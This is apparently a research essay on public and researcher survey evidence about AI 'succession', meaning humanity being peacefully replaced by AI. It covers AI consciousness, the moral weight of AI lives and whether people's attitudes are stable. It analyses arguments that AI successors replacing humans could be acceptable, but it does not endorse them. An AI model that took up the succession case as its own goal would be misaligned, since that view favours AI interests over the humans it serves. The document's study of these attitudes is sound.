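The public is more inclined than the researchers to think AI will never be conscious, but otherwise the two groups' forecasts are similar. If the public thinks conscious AI is more likely than not by 2100, it seems odd that they rate an AI from 2200 below an ant.

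The two results can both be right because the questions differ. Even an AI that could barely see or feel would make the forecast come true, whereas participants rated how rich Emma's inner life was. Emma's rating is more relevant to succession because a future full of minds that experienced about as much as ants would have little of what most people value in ours.

Suppose Femi nevertheless raised his estimate from 10% to 60%, the public's median for 2100. His c would rise to 0.6, and he would count peaceful replacement as a loss of 80 instead of 180. Even if he were certain, the loss would only fall to zero, because he expects conscious AIs to do as well as humans but no better. Someone who stopped doubting that AIs were conscious might therefore become indifferent to replacement, but would need another reason to want it.

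The researchers and the public also disagree about what an AI could do without subjective experience. A majority of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or judge, or write complex books. There was no ability on the list for which a majority of researchers thought this. People who share the public's view may readily assume that brilliant successors would be conscious, but the researchers' answers imply that an AI civilisation could be brilliant and feel nothing.

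Successionists can find expert support for the view that digital minds are possible. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of specialists, found that most favoured the view that such minds are possible in principle. Some argued that the brain's function matters, not its material, and others thought it parochial to suppose that only biological material could produce consciousness. According to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, a 2020 survey of more than 1,000 philosophers found that nearly 40% were inclined to think some future AIs would be conscious, while about 27% were inclined to think they wouldn't. Both Femi's doubts and Sven's confidence that digital minds are possible therefore have some expert support.

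A scientific theory of consciousness that nearly everyone accepted could settle who is right, but no such theory exists. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, argues that this makes the question of whether AIs are conscious currently intractable, although researchers can study which AIs people perceive as conscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in a forthcoming book also called *AI and Consciousness*, thinks we won't know the answer until we have already made thousands or millions of AIs whose consciousness is in dispute.

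Researchers could test how much doubt about AI consciousness contributes to the public's disagreement with successionists. They could describe a peaceful replacement to all participants and tell a randomly chosen group that experts believe the successors are conscious, since expert endorsement raised the ratings in the earlier experiments. If this increased both belief in the AIs' experiences and acceptance of the replacement, doubt about AI minds would be part of the disagreement. If it increased only belief, people would have to be objecting to something else.

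### Whether AI interests count as much as ours

Someone who is convinced that AIs are conscious might still think an AI's happiness matters less than a person's. The succession
 case depends on AI happiness mattering a good deal, because the AIs' good lives are supposed to make up for the absence of human ones.

Most Americans grant conscious AIs some moral importance. In the 2021 AIMS survey, 75% of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 48% agreed that they deserve a place in the "moral circle", the beings whose interests we should consider. Participants gave animals and the environment more consideration than AIs, and Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) found the same ranking in the next wave, after the release of ChatGPT. In Britain, YouGov found that 53% thought we would have a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility to treat a humanlike AI well.

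None of these answers implies equality, since a person can respect a horse and feel responsible for it without thinking it matters as much as its rider.

Dreksler and colleagues came closer by asking about AIs that the respondent was confident had subjective experience, which should reduce the influence of doubts about AI minds. Respondents tended to agree that the law should protect such AIs and that people should care for them as they do for pets. They were least supportive of giving the AIs autonomy or political rights such as a vote. Support for protecting the AIs' welfare was much lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses.

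Opposition to political rights for AIs is weak evidence of how much people value an AI's happiness, because children and foreign visitors can't vote either, and we don't think their happiness counts for less. Both the public and the researchers were largely divided over whether AIs' welfare deserves protection for their own sake. But someone who says it does could still give an AI's welfare less weight than a person's.

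The AIMS survey includes a more relevant statement, "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." But someone could agree with it simply because they think artificial beings feel nothing. The survey also combines responses to this statement and another, that humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want, into a single score for prejudice against beings that aren't made of carbon. A high score could reflect doubts about AI minds as much as prejudice.

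People's behavior may be more revealing than their stated views. In *Moral Concern for AI*, 498 Americans played a three-round game with the language model GPT-4o. In each round they could earn a small bonus by "harming" the AI, which then vividly described its suffering. If they refrained, it thanked them. On average they harmed it in only 1.4 of the three rounds.

Participants did this even though they thought the AI had little capacity to suffer. Caviola reports that they rated this capacity at 9.5 out of 100 before the game and 15.1 afterwards, where 100 meant a capacity comparable to a human's. Giving up a few cents to avoid a small chance of causing pain is sensible even if an AI's pain matters much less than ours. Some participants may also have disliked reading the pleas, or felt that cruelty was bad for their own character. The game shows that people are reluctant to harm an AI for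 a few cents, but it doesn't show how they would choose between an AI and a human.

This choice matters because a lower weight for AIs can't defeat successionism by itself. We can think of c as three numbers multiplied together:

- the chance that the successors have experiences
- the weight of a good AI life compared with an equally good human life
- the number of good AI lives compared with the number of good human lives that replacement would prevent.

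Sven's c of 1.4 could come from a 70% chance, equal weight and twice as many lives. If he gave each AI life only a tenth of the weight, his c would fall to 0.14, and peaceful replacement would be a loss of 172 instead of a gain. But if he also expected the AIs to have a hundred times as many good lives as humans, c would be 7 and replacement would be a huge gain. Successionists usually expect very large numbers of AI lives. To reject their conclusion on these grounds, someone has to say that AI lives count for almost nothing, or that no number of them can make up for the loss of human ones.

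Researchers could test whether people think this by asking them to choose between rescuing one human and rescuing some number of conscious AIs with equally good lives, and varying the number. If most people treated one AI as equal to one human, they would agree with successionists on this point. If they chose the AIs only once there were ten or a thousand of them, they would disagree with successionists about how much each AI counts, but a large enough number of AIs could in principle outweigh that difference. If they still chose the human over a billion AIs, and said they believed the AIs were conscious, no plausible number of AI lives would persuade them.

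Researchers should use a nationally representative sample to study this disagreement if they can. In the 2024 AIMS study, Prolific participants showed less moral concern for AIs than the representative sample did, even after adjustment for demographic differences. Experiments that rely on Prolific may therefore exaggerate the public's disagreement with successionists.

### Whether the future has to be human

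Hana thinks AIs would be conscious and that their lives would matter as much as ours. She still objects to replacement because she wants humanity to go on. Her disagreement with Sven is about values, so no discovery about machines would resolve it.

The evidence on how many people are like Hana is indirect. People preferred a longer future to a more crowded one with the same number of happy lives, but both futures were human, so we can't infer from their choice what they would think of an AI future.

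Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) analysed the 2021 and 2023 waves of the AIMS survey and found that majorities supported banning sentient AI, AI that is smarter than humans, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. If people only wanted our descendants to inherit the world, they would have less reason to object to enhanced humans, who would presumably be our descendants. Opposition to hybrids and enhancement might mean that many people want the future to belong to humans much like us.

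But people could want these bans for other reasons. They might worry that enhancement would be dangerous or available only to the rich. Someone might support a ban on sentient AI because they worry that the AIs would suffer, and that person might think AIs matter as much as we do. Dreksler and colleagues found that 59% of the public thought AIs with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AIs without it, while 14% disagreed. People who want a ban because of this danger are afraid of D, the harm to people who exist, and may have no view about H.

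Support for a ban also depends heavily on how researchers ask. In the representative 2024 AIMS sample, 66% supported a global ban on developing sentient AI. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 31% of the public supported a government ban on AIs with subjective experience, and 41% opposed one.

Part of the explanation is that the AIMS scale has no neutral point, and its percentages leave out people who choose "no opinion". About 15% chose that option on similar questions in 2021. If the same share did so in 2024, 66% of those with an opinion would be about 56% of everyone. Dreksler and colleagues offered both a neutral answer and "I don't know", so lukewarm supporters of a ban could choose one of those instead. Their respondents were also more willing to disapprove of conscious AI than to outlaw it. When asked whether developers should never choose to build it, 41% agreed and only 31% disagreed.

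AI researchers were more permissive. Only 17% thought developers should never build conscious AIs, and 66% opposed a government ban. This doesn't make them successionists, because someone can want to build conscious AIs as companions, as scientific tools or out of curiosity, and still expect humans to be around.

Most participants in the 2021 AIMS survey also agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans. This conflicts with Sutton's view that treating powerful AIs as mere slaves would be unethical, and it seems clearly opposed to handing AIs the future. But it isn't quite evidence for the human-continuation view. A person may want AIs to obey us while we exist because they fear the alternative, and have no opinion about what AIs should do after a peaceful end to humanity. Consistent with this, participants who felt more threatened by AI were more likely to want it to be subservient.

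It is also unclear what would count as a human future. Participants in the 2021 survey tended to show more concern for AIs they thought were more connected to humans, and exact digital copies of human brains were among the AIs that received more concern. This finding and the higher ratings for an AI that had once been a person suggest that some people might accept uploaded humans as the continuation of humanity but reject AIs built from scratch. For them, replacement by uploads would mean losing little or none of H.

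Asking people to rank human-only, AI-only and shared futures would be the most direct test. If they put the AI-only future last even when it contains ten times as many equally good lives, we can estimate how much they value humanity's continuation. When c is 10, the loss from peaceful replacement is L(1 − 10) + H, or H − 9L, so anyone who still counts it as a loss must have an H more than nine times as large as L. Hana wouldn't count it as a loss, because her L is 20 and her H is 30, which makes the AI-only future better for her than the human one once c exceeds 2.5. She wants humanity to go on, but she could in principle accept a successionist's future if it contained enough good lives.

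This estimate would be reliable only if participants believed that the AIs were conscious and that their lives counted as much as ours. To check, researchers could give another group the same ranking task, but replace the AIs with a new biological species that is as intelligent and happy as we are and evolves on Earth after humans have peacefully died out. Few people would doubt that this species could feel. If participants objected to it as much as to the AIs, they would be objecting to the absence of humans. If they objected only to the AIs, they would be objecting to machines, and an argument that machines can have minds might persuade them.

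## How stable these attitudes are

If many people object to AI successors only because they doubt that machines can feel, a good argument might change their minds. Whether it would depends on how settled their views are. A view can be settled in some ways and not in others:

- It is stable across wordings if people give the same answer when a researcher asks the same thing in different words.
- It is stable under reflection if people keep it after thinking harder, without learning anything new.
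- It is stable under argument if people keep it after hearing reasons to change it.
- It is stable over time if people give the same answer months later, when nobody has tried to influence them.

People can reasonably change their minds after hearing a good argument, but those whose answers depend on an irrelevant difference in wording may not have had much of a view to begin with.

Small changes in a question's wording don't always affect people's answers. In *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a 2018 survey of 395 Americans, people gave similar estimates whether the question used the words "go extinct" or "be wiped out". But answers can differ greatly when the wording changes more. In an April 2023 poll of 2,444 American adults by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 9% in a Monmouth University poll earlier that year.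 Monmouth described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people imagine something frightening.

### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic explanation of unstable survey answers in 1964. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only 65% took the same side both times, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and made one up when asked. Such an answer is called a non-attitude.

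A simple model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity. The model assumes that a share s of people have a fixed opinion and everyone else picks a side at random, so the share who take the same side both times they are asked is s + (1 − s)/2. If that share is 65%, s is 0.3, so 30% of people have a fixed opinion.

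Questions about extinction and AI successors seem likely to produce non-attitudes, which are answers people make up on the spot. The subject rarely comes up in daily life, and political parties have no well-known positions on it for people to adopt. In the 2018 survey, 49 of the 395 participants volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never thought about human extinction. Two earlier polls asked, in identical words, about the chance of extinction within 50 years, and their median answers were 1% and 0.00001%.

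Yet participants in the 2018 survey were fairly confident in their estimates of the chance of extinction in the next 100 years, with a median confidence of 65 out of 100. The most common answer was 100. They may have felt sure that extinction was very unlikely without being sure of the exact number.

Rethink Priorities itself warned that AI polls might measure "pseudo-opinions", because the topic is complicated and probably new to most respondents. It also found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. But people can have firm views on things they seldom think about, such as cannibalism, so this doesn't prove their opinions are empty.

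Views on replacement might be more stable than views on extinction. Converse found that answers were more stable when a question clearly affected a familiar group of people than when it was abstract. "Should AIs take humanity's place?" is about a group that every participant belongs to, whereas extinction questions that ask people to compare the gap between two catastrophes are much more abstract.

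Jenke and King (2026) dispute Converse's explanation in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*. They asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% gave a different answer the second time, and better wording hardly reduced this. Jenke and King think that people's choices are partly random even when they have real preferences. They reject non-attitudes as the main explanation for changed answers on major political issues, where thousands of studies have found consistent preferences. But they accept that everyone lacks opinions on some subjects, and AI successors could easily be one.

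Their results also provide a baseline for how often people change their answers to survey questions. If 23% of people changed their answer to the extinction question, that would be normal for a survey.

Nobody seems to have asked the same people the three-outcome question twice, but the published results limit how many could have been guessing at random. A random guesser would pick the gap between near-extinction and extinction half the time. Only 23% of the British control group picked it, so at most 46% could have been guessing at random, and the share would be that high only if nobody in the group sincerely found extinction uniquely bad. This limit doesn't cover people who made up an answer in a less random way, such as by subtracting the percentages.

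### Why a note moved one answer and arguments hardly moved another

A short note about the long-term future more than doubled the share of British participants who found extinction uniquely bad. This seems hard to reconcile with the finding in *Beliefs about the end of humanity* that the priority people give to preventing extinction is "hard to change by reason-based interventions".

Guessing can't explain the effect of the note, because people who answer at random do so with or without it. Random answers would make the effect look smaller than it is. Suppose each participant has a 13% chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer, which is enough to make 23% of people switch between two askings. If 14% of the control group really found extinction uniquely bad, about 23% would say so. If 50% really found it uniquely bad with the note, 50% would still say so. The note would then have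 raised the true share by 36 percentage points, rather than the measured 27.

One explanation is that the two studies measured different things, so the same small change of view could greatly affect answers to one question while barely affecting answers to the other. For example, someone might rate the harm of everyone dying at 100 and the loss of the future at 50, and find extinction uniquely bad only if the second number is above 60. If the note raises that number to 70, they change their answer, but the total badness of extinction rises only from 150 to 170. If they previously thought a 30% chance of extinction would make prevention the top priority, they should now think so at about 26%.

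The interventions also differed. The ones meant to change people's priorities compared extinction with a threat to one city and taught expected value, but neither addressed the future that extinction would destroy. Someone who cares only about deaths could understand both lessons and still care only about deaths. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which is to show people the note about the future and then ask them to rank preventing extinction against healthcare and poverty.

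Another explanation is that people change a first-time comparison more easily than a long-held priority. Most participants have cared about healthcare for years, and they have to move it down to rank extinction first. Few have ever compared a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. This explanation seems plausible, but the control groups in Coleman and colleagues' two experiments leaned in opposite directions, which would be surprising if priorities were firm. Researchers could test it by asking the same people both questions twice, a month apart, and checking whether the rankings change less than the comparisons.

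The note may also have changed the question people were answering rather than their attitude, since those who learned from it that humanity could recover were now judging a milder catastrophe. To check, researchers could split the note in two, telling one group only that recovery is possible and asking another only to think about the long term. They could also ask everyone again a month later without any note, when a real change of attitude should at least partly remain.

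Schubert and colleagues put different people in each group, so their experiment did not show anyone changing their mind. The difference between the two measures probably explains much of the puzzle, because it follows from how the questions work and requires no special psychological explanation. The information about recovery may well explain some of the rest.

The effect of reflection alone is even less clear, because the link between scores on reflection puzzles and finding extinction uniquely bad is only a correlation. Interviews in which people explain how they reached their answers might help. ORI plans some for its project on public views of extinction, along with experiments on different messages.

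### An hour of argument at Harvard

A March 2026 study did follow the same people, but only for one evening. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard University. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

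Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if nobody did much to restrain AI companies. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, using the midpoint of each range.

The change was smaller than the median suggests, because the ranges are so wide that the median can only stay where it is or jump. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of the topic.

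| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers moved most, as one would expect if they had arrived without firm opinions. The experts' fall comes from just two people.

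Twenty-nine people raised their estimate and six lowered it. If people had been answering at random, about as many would have gone down as up, so something that evening probably pushed the estimates up. It may have been the arguments, or a wish to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. There was no control group that heard a talk on another subject, which would have helped separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering twice.

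The audience was also far from typical. Its median estimate before the talk was 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. Only about half of the 180 people present answered both times. Soares, who was trying to persuade them, is one of the study's two authors. Nobody asked the audience again a week or a month later.

The event also seems to have affected priorities. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. But the statement lists this aim "alongside" others such as preventing pandemics, so people could agree without giving any other aim a lower priority. The survey also had no questions about how bad extinction would be or whether AI successors would make up for it, so attendees could have become more afraid of AI without becoming less willing to be replaced by a good successor.

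Experiments with a control group don't show whether the effects last either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) tested several safety arguments on AI experts. Only 87 of its 111 participants continued past the arguments to the final part of the survey, and there was no later follow-up.

Even a lasting change of opinion might have little practical effect. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. If so, someone could find an argument about extinction convincing and then stop thinking about it. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health.

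### Change over months and years

The best way to measure stability is with a panel, in which researchers interview the same people repeatedly. No published panel seems to have asked how bad extinction would be or whether AI successors would be acceptable. The closest data come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey of American adults in February and March 2026 and another in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both.

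People's first and second answers about AI's expected impact on the United States over the next ten years had a correlation of 0.64, about the same as for how often they said they used AI (0.66). Many people gave a somewhat different answer the second time, but their answers clearly weren't random. The correlation may slightly overstate how stable the public's views are, because it covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people, presumably leaving out those who were unsure at least once.

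Among Americans as a whole, the share expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Opinion can evidently move fast when an issue affects people's neighbourhoods, but extinction may stay abstract for much longer.

Most other evidence on change over time comes from asking new samples the same question, which shows how overall opinion changes but not which individuals changed their minds. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% did in 2025 and 39% did in 2026, so comparing only the first and last polls would miss the drop and recovery. Among adults under 30, the share rose by 11 points in one year, to 47%.

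Trends also depend on the question. Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* reports four polls between August 2023 and January 2026 that asked people to call AI either a benefit or a risk. The share choosing "risk" grew among men and women, and among people with and without degrees. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did so in 2026. Many of them would have to choose "benefit" or "risk" in the Research!America poll.

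Awareness of AI as a possible cause of extinction has grown more steadily. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, asked Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. In December 2022, 7% named AI or something similar, such as robots. The share rose to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later and 24% in the latest survey, according to Otto in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Each survey had about 300 participants, so the rise from 7% to 24% is too large to be chance. But the participants came from Prolific, and they may follow technology news more closely than most people do. Otto calls the method rough and doesn't put much weight on the 24% figure.

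Estimates of the overall chance of extinction look steadier. The median American estimate for the next 100 years was 5% in both the 2018 survey and Coleman and colleagues' first study in 2022. The belief may be stable, or people may just choose 5% to mean "unlikely but possible". The second explanation seems more likely, because the medians in the two earlier polls were far apart despite identical wording.

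In 2019, before the Covid-19 pandemic and ChatGPT, Schubert and colleagues published their results on whether people think extinction is uniquely bad. Either event could have changed how people think about catastrophes, but we can't tell without a recent repeat of the question. Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI are rare. Rethink Priorities now runs a tracking survey that could help. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and David_Moss, 2025) describes its second wave, which had about 5,600 participants. Adding the three outcomes from the 2019 study and a question about AI successors would make it possible to track these attitudes over time.

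Opinion on AI seems to still be forming. Jerusalem Demsas, editor-in-chief of The Argument, said of her magazine's 2026 poll that "nothing is stable or stagnant".

### Whether discomfort makes successionism attractive

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay about how ideas spread, predicts one way opinion could shift. Its prediction starts from the discomfort people feel when they think about AI. People who build AI and know the arguments about its dangers find it hard to see themselves as heroes. Others feel sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, or dread extinction. Most people have also learned to think of technological progress as good, which clashes with warnings that it could kill them.

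According to the essay, people are drawn to ideas that relieve this tension, and as they combine and pass on ideas, they will eventually find ones that relieve it well. Successionism is a good candidate because it presents AI developers as heroes on the winning side of history and promises a good future. Its appeal should be strongest among people close to AI development, and should grow as very powerful AI gets nearer.

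The essay acknowledges that developers can feel better in other ways, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first, and that successionism is likely to be less common. People outside the industry have an even easier option, which is to avoid thinking about the subject, as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest they do. So even if the hypothesis is right about AI companies, it gives little reason to expect successionism to spread among the general public.

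One commenter complained that the essay explains its opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. This is a fair complaint, since an idea can be both comforting and true. The essay says it is setting aside whether successionism is true, but it also calls successionism false and dangerous. Another commenter suggested that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness, because they take it for granted that progress is good.

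*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. This is limited evidence that fear of extinction isn't pushing many researchers towards successionism. A researcher can worry most about misinformation and still feel uneasy about extinction, and the essay is mainly about people near the most advanced AI, who are a small part of the field.

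The low figure is also compatible with the hypothesis because successionism may already have calmed the successionists who now feel no fear. Researchers can't distinguish these people from those who were never afraid by surveying them only once. They would have to follow a group of AI developers for several years, measuring their discomfort first and their views on succession later. If the hypothesis is right, the most uncomfortable developers should be the most likely to become successionists and should feel better afterwards, whereas the sceptical reader would expect the new successionists to have been calm all along.

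A quicker approach would be an experiment that randomly assigns people to read a frightening text about powerful AI, a hopeful text about equally powerful AI, or something unrelated. Everyone would then rate their agreement with several statements, some successionist and some offering other kinds of comfort, such as that the danger is exaggerated. If about 5% of people normally agree with the successionist statements, a study with 430 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. The hopeful text is needed because reading about powerful AI might make succession seem more plausible without making anyone uncomfortable. If both AI texts raised agreement equally, discomfort would probably not be the cause.
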